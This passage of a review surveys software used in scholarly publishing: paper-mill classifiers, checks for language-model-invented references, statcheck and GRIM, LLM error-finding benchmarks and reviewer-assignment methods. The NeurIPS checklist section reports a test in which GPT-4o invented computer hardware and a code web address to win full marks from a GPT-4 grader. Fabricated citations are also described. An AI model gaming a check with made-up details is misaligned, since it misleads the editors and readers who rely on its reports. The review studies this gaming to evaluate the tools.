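There is better evidence for other groups. The model flagged only 2% of American papers, so it can't have wrongly flagged more than about 2% of the genuine ones. The flag rate doesn't give a similarly low limit for Chinese papers, of which the model flagged 177,907. The model also flagged 72% of 873 papers in which earlier studies had found wrong DNA sequences or cell lines, without having any information about those errors. That is encouraging, but many of these papers may share the mills' usual topics and countries. A fair test would use genuine Chinese papers from ordinary journals, matched to the mill papers by topic and year. Scancar and colleagues suggest manually verifying a larger and more varied set of Chinese papers.

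Training on retracted papers also limits the model to learning from mills that have already been caught, and Hindawi's journals supplied more of the retracted papers than any other source. The number of flagged papers stopped growing after 2022. Publishers may be blocking more mill papers, but mills may also have switched to templates the model doesn't recognize, and PubMed is slow to list recent papers. A mill that uses a language model to write each abstract from scratch may not need templates.

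Three journals are now trying the model on new submissions. They never reject a paper on its result alone, and they do not tell authors when it flags a paper, so that mills cannot adapt. The drawback is that an honest author under suspicion cannot respond until an editor raises a specific concern.

### References that do not exist

Language models have made invented references, another warning sign, much more common. When a model writes a reference from memory, it may produce a plausible title and attribute it to real people. Naddaf and Quill (2026) give an example from psychology in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*. The cited article doesn't exist, but its listed authors are real and have published together, the volume and page numbers are plausible, and the DOI, a permanent identifier, begins like others from the same journal. Other references point to a real paper but get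 its title, authors or year wrong. Ansari analysed 100 invented references in papers from NeurIPS 2025 and found that 66 were complete fabrications, as summarised in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026).

Tests of the models are a poor guide to how many such references reach journals. The same summary reports rates from 14% to 95% across 13 models, but researchers often test models under conditions few authors would choose. For example, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) switched off web search in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*. Authors also remove some of the bad references themselves.

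To check a reference, a program splits it into title, authors, year and journal, looks it up in a database such as Crossref or PubMed, and compares the details. A failed lookup often has an innocent cause. For *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in preprints and journal articles. Their first lookup matched 95.1%, which would leave about two unmatched references in a paper with 40. Removing websites and other non-academic sources cut the unmatched share to 2.33%, and correcting titles that the program had misread cut it to 1.54%. They then searched Google Scholar for the rest.

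An editor who relied on the first lookup would therefore suspect nearly everyone. Unusual formatting, a missing DOI or a database error can cause a lookup to miss a real article. It can also miss articles published in regional journals in other languages, so authors who cite local research are likely to face more false alarms.

The results of a manual check depend greatly on how much the suspected cases were sorted beforehand. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of research on computing education, manually checked 464 suspicious references and confirmed only 30 as invented. Naddaf and Quill worked with the company Grounded AI, which ranked more than 4,000 publications by how suspicious their references were. They checked the top 100 by hand and found at least one apparently non-existent source in 65. Another 22 were false alarms, and 13 remained unclear.

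### How common invented references are

In the largest audit of individual references, published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues examined 2.47 million biomedical papers. They compared each reference that had a PubMed number with the record under that number, according to the method quoted in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the rates by year.

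*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports nearly 300 papers with invented references at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three conferences on language technology. Half of these papers were at the most recent conference. Naddaf and Quill give the percentages for these conferences and for four others studied by Bienz and colleagues.

| Papers examined | Share with at least one invented reference |
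|---|---|
| Biomedical papers, 2023 (Topaz) | 0.04% |
| Biomedical papers, 2025 (Topaz) | 0.22% |
| Biomedical papers, first seven weeks of 2026 (Topaz) | 0.36% |
| Publications from five large publishers, 2025 (Naddaf and Quill) | at least about 1.6% |
| Language-technology conferences, 2024 (Sakai and colleagues) | about 0.3% |
| Language-technology conferences, 2025 (Sakai and colleagues) | 2.6% |
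| Four other computing conferences, 2025 (Bienz) | 2% to 6%, including reworded titles |

Topaz's rates are probably far too low. The audit left out the 23% of references without a PubMed number, and a wholly invented article will often have none. According to Practical Neurology, the team also estimated how many of its flags were right, but not how many invented references it missed. The tenfold rise is more informative than the rates themselves because the method stayed the same.

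Zhao and colleagues got much higher figures with a statistical approach. The share of references they couldn't match was steady until late 2022, so they treated that level as ordinary error and counted only the later increase as invented. By August 2025 that increase came to 0.27% of references in the journal articles they sampled from PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, a preprint server for the social sciences. Topaz's team, using the same PubMed Central collection, confirmed 4,046 invented references among 97.1 million, or 0.004%, according to ThePrint. The true rate for journals is probably between 0.004% and 0.27%, since the statistical method would also count failed lookups from any other cause that grew after 2022.

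Both studies found that most affected papers contain only a few invented references. In Topaz's audit, 2,564 of the 2,810 affected papers had one or two. This looks more like careless use of a language model than mass fabrication, and Zhao and colleagues found invented references more often among authors with few earlier publications. But CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025 that shared two core authors and contained 15 invented references in total, which suggests a paper mill.

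Rates of invented references appear higher among submissions. The company GPTZero checked more than 700,000 references for ICLR 2026 and flagged 9,000 for a manual check. The flagged references were in about 1,000 manuscripts, or 5% of submissions. The organisers rejected papers confirmed to contain invented references but did not say how many there were. Alison Johnston, who edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references.

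Grounded AI's chief executive concludes from a similar difference that publishers catch a large proportion of these references. But when Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints into journals, 85.3% of the invented references remained. Both findings can be true because journals reject many weak manuscripts that happen to contain invented references, but seem to do little to correct the reference lists of the papers they accept.

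### What to do about an invented reference

An editor can ask the author for a copy of the cited article, which settles most cases quickly. It is less clear what should happen next. Springer Nature told Naddaf and Quill that it withdraws submissions with invented references, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may allow a revision if the conclusions are unaffected. Johnston bars the authors from resubmitting the paper.

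Automatic rejection seems too harsh for a single bad reference, because a translation or formatting tool can alter a real one without the author noticing. Guillaume Cabanac, who helped identify tortured phrases, found that a paper in a dental journal had cited a garbled version of the preprint about them as an article in *Nature*. An author explained that ChatGPT had suggested the reference, and the journal corrected it. Invented references are more serious when the references are themselves the data, as in a literature review. Resnik and Hosseini argue in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* that inventing them can then amount to fabricating data.

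Checking before publication matters all the more because corrections are rare. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers the audit flagged remained uncorrected.

### Publishers' own tools

Large publishers have built their own screening systems. According to STM (2026), some have integrity teams of more than 100 people. NISO (2025), a standards organisation, describes Springer Nature's tools for detecting nonsense text, problematic images and irrelevant references. Springer Nature has given the nonsense-text detector to the Integrity Hub, and STM says the company has used it successfully across its journals and books.

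The company's *Research Integrity* page also lists automated checks for duplicate submissions, retracted references and odd phrases, and says a person verifies the decisions. Springer Nature received over 3.1 million submissions in 2025. At that volume, a check that wrongly flagged 1% of sound manuscripts could cast suspicion on about 30,000 a year.

Most of these tools seem to have no public error rate. Frontiers told Naddaf and Quill that its system flags possible reference problems in about 5% of manuscripts and that some of the flags are wrong, but did not say how many. Wiley has not disclosed the technology behind its mill detector, according to Pellegrina and Helmy (2025), in *Correction*. IOP Publishing's head of research integrity says in a testimonial for STM that the Hub has reduced hours of manual review to moments, which is evidence of speed but not of accuracy. IOP also uses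 Grounded AI's reference checker, which did get a partial outside test in the 100 papers that Naddaf and Quill checked.

Publishers have good reason to keep the details of their tools secret, since paper mills would use those details to avoid detection. But a mill would learn little from an error rate. Scancar and colleagues withheld their model and still published its sensitivity and specificity, and publishers could do the same.

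## Checking statistics, methods and reporting

An editor can sometimes prove with arithmetic that a manuscript contains a mistake, whereas a paper-mill detector can give only a probability. When a paper reports both the result of a calculation and the numbers used in it, a program can redo the calculation without the raw data.

### Recomputing p-values

Researchers who compare two groups often report a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (which depend on the sample size) and a p-value. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if any difference were due to chance alone. Many fields call a result statistically significant if p is below .05. The test statistic and degrees of freedom determine the p-value, so anyone can use them to check it.

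The free program statcheck, developed by Nuijten, Epskamp and colleagues, searches a paper for results in American Psychological Association style, recalculates each p-value and compares it with the reported one, allowing for rounding. For example, a t statistic of 2.20 with 28 degrees of freedom, written t(28) = 2.20, has a p-value of about .036. If the paper reports .02, statcheck flags an inconsistency, but the result is significant either way. If it reports .06, statcheck flags a decision error, because the paper presents a significant result as non-significant.

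Either flag could be a false alarm. A one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction, halves the p-value to .018, which rounds to .02. According to *Fidelity of Statistical Reporting in 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies* (2020), statcheck can recognise some one-sided tests by searching the paper for keywords, but its developers concede that it does not recognise p-values corrected for multiple tests. Authors who run two tests may double each p-value to compensate. They would then correctly report .07 here, and statcheck would flag a decision error. *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker* (Böschen, 2024) points out that, conversely, authors who should have made such a correction but did not will pass the check.

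*Making error detection easier*, a 2015 guest post on Retraction Watch by one of the developers, reported that half of psychology papers contained at least one inconsistency and that one in eight contained one that might have affected a conclusion.

Critics dispute how well the program finds such errors. Böschen cites Schmidt's reanalysis of the developers' own validation data, which put statcheck's sensitivity at only 52%. Böschen also tested the program on 187 short made-up results. It skipped a result if a semicolon replaced the comma before the p-value, or if an effect size appeared between the test and the p-value. When Böschen labelled one result with each capital and small letter in turn, statcheck read 46 of the 52 versions and misclassified 43 of those as chi-square tests.

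Böschen's conclusion that nobody should use statcheck to look for errors goes too far. Made-up results don't show how often real papers contain such formats, and Böschen wrote a competing program. A skipped result does little harm as long as the editor doesn't treat a missing flag as approval. False alarms are a greater worry, but an editor can settle most of them by redoing the calculation and asking the authors which test they used.

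Journals that adopted statcheck seem to have benefited. *Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline*, by Nuijten and Wicherts, compared two psychology journals that used statcheck during peer review with two similar journals that did not. Across more than 147,000 statistics from over 7,000 articles, inconsistencies fell more steeply at the journals that used it. Those journals chose to adopt statcheck, so their other reforms may explain part of the decline. The study also covers only results that software could extract, and a consistent p-value can still come from the wrong test.

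### Means that cannot occur

Another check, the GRIM test, needs only a mean and a sample size. Suppose 20 people answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, and the paper reports a mean of 3.47. Their answers must add up to a whole number. A total of 69 gives a mean of 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50, so no set of answers can give 3.47.

The possible means of n whole-number answers are 1/n apart. With 20 people, only 20 of the 100 possible two-decimal endings can occur, so a mean with a random typing error in its decimals has roughly an 80% chance of failing the test. With 90 people the chance is about 10%, and with 100 or more every two-decimal mean is possible, so the test is useless.

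A failed test means something in the report is wrong or missing, but the cause may be trivial. If one of the 20 people skipped the question, 19 answers adding up to 66 would give 3.47. If each person's score was the average of three questions, 60 answers adding up to 208 would also give 3.47. An editor should rule out such explanations before suspecting that anyone invented the data.

### Looking for required items

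Other programs, such as Penelope.ai, check whether a paper contains the information readers need. SciScore searches the methods section for statements about matters such as random assignment, blinding and sample size. StatReviewer checks the reporting of statistics and methods.

A program that checks methods reporting can find a statement without verifying that it is true or that the authors used the method well. Researchers may report that they assigned patients at random, even though the doctors could see the next assignment and steer sicker patients away from the new drug. A paper may include a sample-size calculation that assumes an implausibly large effect. Authors can therefore raise a paper's score for methods reporting by adding sentences, without improving the research.

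There is also little public evidence of accuracy, as with much of the software that Kousha and Thelwall reviewed. Even a program that found every required statement would be useful mainly as a reminder to authors, and its value would depend on whether they improved their papers in response.

### The NeurIPS checklist assistant

NeurIPS tested such reminders with a language model in 2024. The conference requires authors to answer 15 questions about their paper, for example whether it discusses its limitations, reports error bars and gives enough detail for others to repeat the experiments. Authors must also justify each answer.

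*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes how volunteer authors could have GPT-4 check their checklist answers before the deadline. For each question, the assistant sent GPT-4 the volunteers' answer and justification, the conference's guidelines and the text of the paper. GPT-4 returned comments and a score, which the volunteers saw as either "no concerns" or "needs improvement". Reviewers did not see the results.

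The assistant received 234 submissions, some of them repeat versions of the same paper. It flagged at least 8 of the 15 questions for improvement in every submission, and 12 or more in over half. Because it flagged so many, the ratings did little to help authors decide what to fix first.

Still, of the 63 authors who answered surveys both before and after using the assistant, about 70% found it useful, roughly 20 percentage points fewer than had expected to. About 70% also planned to change their paper or checklist. Authors complained of inaccuracy in 20 of the 52 responses that described problems, and of excessive strictness in 14. In one case the assistant mistook a thought experiment for a real one and asked for details of the set-up. Most users did not answer the second survey, and all had volunteered, so a typical author might be less enthusiastic.

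Authors described modest changes. In 35 survey responses, they named specific changes. The most common, in 14 responses, was a fuller justification in the checklist itself. Only six mentioned adding detail about experiments, datasets or computing. Authors submitted 40 papers to the assistant a second time, after rewriting at least one justification in 39 of them. More than half of the rewritten justifications were at least twice as long as before.

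Goldberg and colleagues conclude that people who used the assistant were more likely to make substantive revisions, but their data can't show this because they had no comparison group. They also compared the two versions of the checklists rather than the two versions of the papers, so the papers may hardly have changed.

Another reason for caution is that the assistant can be fooled. To test for cheating, Goldberg and colleagues asked another model, GPT-4o, to rewrite the justifications in three rounds, using the assistant's feedback but leaving the papers unchanged. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. GPT-4o had invented computer hardware and a web address for the code, and the assistant gave these justifications full marks even though it had the paper's text. A journal that used such scores in its decisions would reward authors for making things up. Showing the feedback only to authors,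 as NeurIPS did, removes most of the incentive to do this.

### Language models that search for errors

Language models can also look for errors that no fixed calculation would reveal, such as a gap in a proof or a conclusion that the data contradict. Researchers usually test this ability with planted errors, as Biswas and colleagues did for AAAI.

Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark FLAWS from papers accepted by a leading machine-learning conference. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 alter passages so that one of each paper's main claims no longer held. Five models then read the altered papers and each listed up to ten suspicious passages, starting with the most serious. GPT-5 did best, but its list included the planted error in only 39.1% of the 713 tests, and its top three entries included it in 19.2%.

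Newer models have done much better on other tests. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026), the best system was OpenAIReview, a free program from the University of Chicago, running on GPT-5.5. It found 71.6% of the errors planted in papers from eight fields. The program reads a paper one passage at a time and keeps notes on earlier definitions and claims. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), GPT-5.5 caught 71 of 100 errors in psychology papers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the best systems found 71% of the errors planted in astrophysics papers and 81% of those in machine-learning papers.

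Results depend heavily on the model and the instructions. When Zubeldia and colleagues used a one-sentence prompt to request a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Detailed instructions on what to check raised Claude's rate to 53.3% and Gemini's to 37.3% but barely changed GPT-5.5's. Specialised commercial tools can also miss most errors. Reviewer3 caught 30 of Litvak's 100 errors and 26.5% of those planted by Nguyen and colleagues, who note that it is designed to return only a few high-priority comments.

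Models are especially poor at noticing what is missing. The seven of Litvak's errors that every system missed were all deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the study's preregistration details and a statement that the authors had reported every measure, and no system flagged either omission. A program that checks a paper against a list of required items is better suited to this task.

Checking numbers is easier for a model that can run code. With the detailed instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 found 79% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers by reading alone, and 91% when it could write and run short programs. With the one-sentence request, it wrote no programs and found only 42%. Running code might also overcome statcheck's main weakness, since a language model could read results in any format and pass the numbers to a program that recomputes the p-value. The model alone is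 not a safe substitute for that program. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two older models working from text found only 67% and 28% of the p-value errors and other invalid statistical claims.

### Planted and real errors

A planted error may be easier to find than a real one because it contradicts the rest of the paper. If someone changes the sample size in the methods section, the old number may still appear in a table. But an author who has misunderstood a statistical test will probably write the whole paper to match that misunderstanding. Nguyen and colleagues add that a model may plant the kinds of errors that other models easily detect.

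But planted errors can also be unusually hard to find. Xi and colleagues discarded every error that the model could find again after planting it, along with others that looked too easy. Only 7% of the errors GPT-5 planted remained, so the 39.1% was measured on errors selected for difficulty. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) planted 90 errors in five of their own papers, and a checker built on GPT-5 found 60% of them. Some planted "errors" are not actually wrong. Nguyen and colleagues inspected 40 of theirs and considered only 33 clearly valid, so a perfect reviewer might not have scored 100%.

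*Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (Zhang and Abernethy, 2025) tested models on real errors. Its dataset was 245 papers, mostly in mathematics and physics, that their authors had withdrawn from arXiv with an explanation of what was wrong. OpenAI's o3 model could report up to five problems per paper, and its list included the acknowledged error in 48% of cases, at a cost of about six cents a paper. A match counted only if two judging models both accepted it. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only judge, the figure would have been 80%, partly because Gemini sometimes accepted a vaguely described error as a match.

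| Test | Errors | Best system | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | 713 planted, easy ones removed | GPT-5, up to ten passages | 39% |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 90 planted in AI papers | Checker built on GPT-5 | 60% |
| Litvak | 100 planted in psychology papers | GPT-5.5 | 71% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Planted in papers from eight fields | OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | 72% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 177 planted in astrophysics papers | Skepthical, the team's own system | 71% |
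| Zubeldia and colleagues | 180 planted in machine-learning papers | GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions | 81% |
| Zhang and Abernethy | Real errors in 245 withdrawn papers | o3, up to five problems, reading PDFs | 48% |

The differences between rows reflect the choice of errors as well as the quality of the models. Detection of real errors seems to have improved quickly, though perhaps by less than the published results suggest. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced SPOT, a collection of errors that authors or retraction notices had acknowledged. A year later, *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reported that a single request to a newer model would have caught more than half of SPOT's errors in equations and proofs, and gave the earlier best result as 21.1%. However, the 21.1% appears to come from the whole collection, which also includes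 many duplicated figures.

Real errors are also limited as test material because someone must already have found them. The collection therefore omits errors that everyone has missed, the ones a journal would most like a model to catch.

### False alarms

Finding more errors is of little use if an editor has to read too many comments to reach them. GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors in Litvak's ten papers, but it made 512 comments, or about 51 per paper. Some of the other comments may have been correct, since the original papers had flaws of their own, but Litvak did not check.

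Estimates of how many flags are right vary widely. Bianchi and colleagues themselves checked 316 flags on published AI papers and confirmed 263, or 83%. Zhang and Abernethy estimated an average of 30% for o3. Much of the gap may come from what each team counted. Bianchi and colleagues accepted any objective mistake, including a wrong cross-reference, while Zhang and Abernethy asked for critical problems. Bianchi and colleagues considered only 86 of their confirmed mistakes potentially substantive, or 27% of all the flags. That share may be higher than usual, because they chose papers in which the checker had already reported something substantive.

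Zubeldia and colleagues found lower rates of false alarms. On unaltered papers, fewer than 10% of most systems' flags were judged clearly false, but flags about mathematics were much less reliable. Across the leading systems, 30% of the mathematical flags on astrophysics papers and 67% of those on machine-learning papers were false. The judges were mostly language models, which may make the same mistakes as the systems they were judging, and some doubtful flags were counted as ambiguous instead of false.

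Nguyen and colleagues let the public try OpenAIReview and received 407 positive and 283 negative votes on its comments. They attributed 39% of the negative votes to false alarms and another 17% to trivial criticisms by the program. People voted on only 2.5% of the comments, so the votes are better evidence of what annoys users than of how often the program is wrong.

An editor should not reject a manuscript just because a model reports errors in it. Bianchi and colleagues' checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of 2,500 published papers. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three freely available models reported "clear errors" in most of the published articles they read.

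A short list of the most serious problems, each with the passage it refers to, is more practical than a long list, although it will miss more. Authors are often the best people to check the list first, since they know the work and can quickly dismiss many false alarms. If a problem could change the paper's conclusions, the editor should still ask a reviewer to check the authors' answer.

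## Finding and assigning reviewers

An editor needs a subject expert to check a disputed error or judge a whole manuscript. A journal editor looks among researchers worldwide for two or three with the right expertise and enough time, and any of them may decline. A conference has already recruited its reviewers and must divide thousands of papers among them within days. Software for both tasks starts by estimating how well each candidate's expertise fits the manuscript.

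### How software measures expertise

Most programs judge researchers by their publications. Charlin and Zemel (2013), in *The Toronto Paper Matching System*, describe an influential one that they first built for the 2010 NeurIPS conference. It joins each reviewer's past papers into one long document and works out how often each word occurs there. The basic score for a manuscript is

score = Σ ln p(word | the reviewer's papers),

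summed over all the words in the manuscript. The score is highest for the reviewer whose papers would be most likely to yield those words if someone drew words from them at random. A single word that the reviewer had never used would have a probability of zero and ruin the score, so the program mixes in the word's frequency across everyone's papers.

The exact code is not public, so later studies have tested an open version that compares weighted word counts, a method called TF-IDF. Rarer words get more weight:

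weight = uses in the document × ln(all documents ÷ documents containing the word)

If 8,000 of 10,000 papers contain "patients" and 50 contain "melatonin", one use of "melatonin" counts about 24 times as much as one use of "patients". The program then treats the weights for the manuscript and for the reviewer's papers as two lists of numbers, a and b, and calculates

affinity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|).

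This is 1 if both texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share none.

Word counts miss the link between "insomnia" and "sleeplessness". Newer programs represent each paper's meaning as a list of numbers called a text embedding, as some plagiarism checkers do. SPECTER, one of the programs available on the conference platform OpenReview, was trained on citations to give related papers similar embeddings.

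A program that compares the manuscript with each of a reviewer's papers has to combine the resulting scores. Using only the highest score can overrate a reviewer because of a single paper. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RATE*, give the example of a specialist in another area who once co-authored a paper on graph learning and could therefore rank near the top for a manuscript on graphs. Averaging the scores, however, penalises reviewers who work on several subjects.

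Editors should also be wary of reading an affinity score as a percentage. *Traditional statistical representations outperform generative AI in identifying expert peer reviewers* (Amado Olivo, Jerabkova and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on the same telescope proposals. The embedding program SPECTER2 never gave a score below .75, and TF-IDF never gave one above .50. A score of .75 could therefore be the worst match in SPECTER2, even though it is higher than any score TF-IDF gave.

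### How well scores match real expertise

Researchers usually know better than anyone else what they are competent to review. *A Gold Standard Dataset for the Reviewer Assignment Problem* (Stelmakh, Wieting and colleagues, 2023) reports 477 ratings by 58 computer scientists, who scored their own expertise from 1 to 5 on papers they had read in the past year. The test was whether a program, given two papers rated by the same person, gave the higher score to the one that person knew better. Guessing would be right half the time.

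| Method | Right when one paper was familiar (4 or more) and the other was not (2 or less) | Right when both were familiar (4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF, titles and abstracts | 80% | 62% |
| TF-IDF, full texts | 84% | 64% |
| ELMo, a general-purpose embedding | 70% | 57% |
| SPECTER | 85% | 57% |
| SPECTER with several embeddings per paper | 88% | 60% |

Even the best program got 12% of the clear cases wrong. This error rate may be higher than in ordinary use, since participants were encouraged to include papers that might fool the software. The sample is also small, so the differences between the better programs could be due to chance, and 40% of participants came from one university. In the journal version of the paper, Stelmakh, Wieting and colleagues (2025) found that SPECTER2 was best on titles and abstracts, TF-IDF did equally well with full texts, and off-the-shelf language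 models did worse than the specialised programs.

An editor, however, has one paper and must choose between people. Liu and colleagues collected 1,055 of researchers' ratings of their own expertise on AI papers by email. Most came from different researchers on different papers, so they gave only about 210 pairs of reviewers for the same paper. TF-IDF picked the better-qualified reviewer in 70% of pairs, SPECTER2 in 74%, and RATE, the team's own program, in 77%. RATE uses a language model to extract keywords from a researcher's papers of the past two years, and it keeps repeated keywords so that frequent topics count for more. Experts then compared lists of three suggested reviewers for 100 papers without knowing which program had produced them. They preferred RATE's list to TF-IDF's in 42% of cases, preferred TF-IDF's in 8%, and had no preference in the rest. Embeddings trained for the task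 seem better than counting words, but by less than their complexity might suggest.

Liu and colleagues chose whom to ask by searching for people who had written similar papers, yet only 43% of the ratings were 4 or 5, and 29% were 1 or 2. Being an author of a similar paper is evidently a weak sign of expertise. Some of these people may have been junior or minor co-authors, and RATE ignores the order of authors.

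### Why asking a chatbot works poorly

Language models tend to approve almost any plausible reviewer. In *MERIT*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3.5-Plus whether researchers were suitable to review particular papers, and compared its answers with the researchers' self-ratings. The reported precision and recall imply that the model approved 481 of 610 pairings, when only 254 were suitable. It missed hardly any suitable reviewers, but about half of those it approved were unsuitable.

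Yang and colleagues improved on this by making a much smaller model list the kinds of expertise a paper needs before judging any reviewer. If a paper presents a new optimisation algorithm and tests it on a standard benchmark, an expert on the benchmark and an expert on optimisation may both have high affinity scores, but the optimisation expert can better judge the main contribution. To approve a reviewer, the model should find evidence of expertise in at least one core area and one other. After training, it approved 335 of the 610 pairings, and 208 of those approvals were correct.

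Running even a small model on every pairing of paper and reviewer would be expensive. AAAI's 2026 conference, with about 23,000 papers in full review and 28,000 committee members, had more than 600 million possible pairings. Checking them all would cost over $600,000 at a hypothetical tenth of a cent each. Yang and colleagues therefore used their model's judgements on a sample to train an embedding program, which needs to process each text only once or a few times. The program ordered 77.8% of pairs correctly across the test sets, against 76.9% for RATE. The gain is small, and members of the same team collected some of the data.

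Language models look even worse when they have to rank reviewers. DeepSeek-V3.2 ordered only 50% of Liu and colleagues' reviewer pairs correctly, which is no better than guessing. This is probably partly because it gave many reviewers the same score. Ties counted as failures in this measure but carried no penalty in another, on which the model did fairly well. Tied scores would still give an editor little help in choosing between candidates.

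The telescope study by Amado Olivo and colleagues is less damning than its title suggests. For each of 435 proposals, they tested whether a program would rank one of the proposal's own investigators, who also served as a reviewer, among the 25 best of 379 candidates. TF-IDF did so 79.5% of the time and GPT-4o mini 51.5%. But this test favours TF-IDF, which matches words, because people reuse their own vocabulary. Recognising an author is also a different task from finding someone else who can judge the work. When Amado Olivo and colleagues used reviewers' self-rated expertise instead, the scores for ranking quality were much closer, .832 for TF-IDF and .811 for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini is also old and small, so its results are weak evidence about the best current models.

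Funding agencies use similar software. The system at China's science foundation compares grant applications with potential reviewers' publications and past projects, and excludes the applicants' colleagues, co-authors, and former tutors and students. Its reported accuracy of about 80% is hard to compare with the percentages above, because Kousha and Thelwall don't say what counted as a correct choice.

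### Distributing papers over a fixed pool

A conference cannot give every paper its highest-scoring reviewers, because the same few people would receive hundreds of papers. Suppose there are two reviewers and two papers, and each reviewer can take one.

| | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | .90 | .85 |
| Reviewer 2 | .80 | .20 |

A program that assigned the best-matched pair first would give paper A to reviewer 1 and paper B to reviewer 2, for a total score of 1.10. Swapping the reviewers gives paper A a slightly worse match but raises the total to 1.65.

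With s for the affinity of each pair, and y equal to 1 if the reviewer gets the paper and 0 if not, Charlin and Zemel's program looks for the assignment that maximises

Σ s × y,

while giving every paper the required number of reviewers and keeping every reviewer within a maximum load. Organisers can also rule out pairs with a conflict of interest. Standard optimisation methods can solve this for a large conference, which a committee working by hand could not.

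The assignment with the highest total score can be unfair to individual papers. Suppose reviewer 1 scores .95 on paper C and .50 on paper D, while reviewer 2 scores .50 on C and .10 on D. The highest total, 1.05, comes from giving C to reviewer 1 and D to reviewer 2, who knows almost nothing about it. The other assignment totals 1.00 and gives both papers a reviewer at .50. Stelmakh and colleagues cite several methods that aim for this kind of balance. Most authors would surely prefer one of these methods if they didn't know which paper would be theirs.

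Adding up scores also ignores the reviewers' combined expertise. Three specialists in the same narrow topic may have the highest total, even if the paper needs a statistician, whose publications share few words with it. At the machine-learning conference ICML in 2012, the Toronto system's scores determined one reviewer per paper, and a senior committee member, who could fill such a gap, chose the other two.

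Many conferences also let reviewers bid on the papers they want. Charlin and Zemel distinguish bids from statements of expertise, since a person can want to read a paper without being competent to judge it. Their program could provisionally assign papers and then ask reviewers to rate their expertise on those papers, which is a good use of reviewers' time.

There is little evidence on whether automated assignment works better than assignment by hand. In *The New Automated IEEE INFOCOM Review Assignment System*, Li and Hou report that software maximising reviewers' total suitability for their assigned papers outperformed manual assignment at a networking conference in 2015 and 2016, but they call their evidence anecdotal.

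### Collusion

Dishonest reviewers can exploit predictable assignment. Two researchers can agree to bid on each other's papers and write favourable reviews. A conflict-of-interest check based on co-authorship won't catch them if they have never published together. Removing bids doesn't fully solve the problem, because reviewers at many conferences choose which publications go into their profiles. A reviewer could select papers that resemble a friend's submission, and the friend could word the abstract to match.

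Jecmen and colleagues proposed making the assignment partly random. In the simplest version, the organisers set a maximum probability, such as 50%, that any reviewer will receive any given paper. The program finds the probabilities that give the highest expected total affinity within that limit, then draws an assignment at random from those probabilities. With a 50% limit, even a reviewer who has manipulated the scores perfectly has at most an even chance of getting a friend's paper.

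Randomizing assignments lowers expected affinity only slightly in crowded fields, where a paper has several good reviewers, but much more for an unusual paper that only one person in the pool understands. With reviewers 1 and 2 and papers A and B, a 50% limit means tossing a coin between total affinities of 1.65 and 1.10, for an average of 1.375, or 17% below the best. An 80% limit would lower the total by only 7% but let a colluder succeed four times in five. If a paper has three available candidates at .90, .88 and .86, choosing among them at random lowers the expected affinity from .90 to .88, or about 2%.

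The draw also only limits collusion. Under a 50% limit, a ring targeting ten papers could still be assigned up to five of them on average. The draw doesn't identify the ring's members either, so organisers would still need to look for pairs who repeatedly bid on and praise each other's work.

### Finding reviewers for a journal

A well-matched reviewer is no help to a journal if they never reply. In the Russian Science Foundation's *No jumps to the king's row*, an official complains that about 40% of invitations to review grant applications produced no review. At that rate, an editor who needs two reviewers would need to invite 3.3 people on average. Affinity scores don't predict who will accept, though a journal could estimate this from its own records of past invitations.

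The commercial reviewer finders had no public evaluations as of 2023, but *Enhancing peer review efficiency* reports a small test in which 20 journal editors assessed AI suggestions for a manuscript. The suggestions overlapped 42% with the editors' own choices, and the editors considered 37% of the other suggestions suitable. If the 42% is a share of the suggestions, about 63% were usable, and an editor would still have to reject more than a third of the names. Selection took 73% less time, which would be worthwhile for an editor who checks the list, but the time saved is not evidence of the quality of the reviews that follow.

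Larger tests may become easier with *FRONTIER-RevRec* (2025), which introduced a dataset of real reviewing records from the publisher Frontiers, covering 177,941 reviewers and 478,379 papers in 209 journals. But editors may not have chosen the best reviewers, and a program trained on these records could score well by repeating editors' habits, including any tendency to ask the same people. Work by Álvarez-García and colleagues (2026), cited by Amado Olivo and colleagues, concerns matching experts to European fellowship proposals with specialised language models, so it would be only indirect evidence about journals.

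### Mistaken identity and overlooked reviewers

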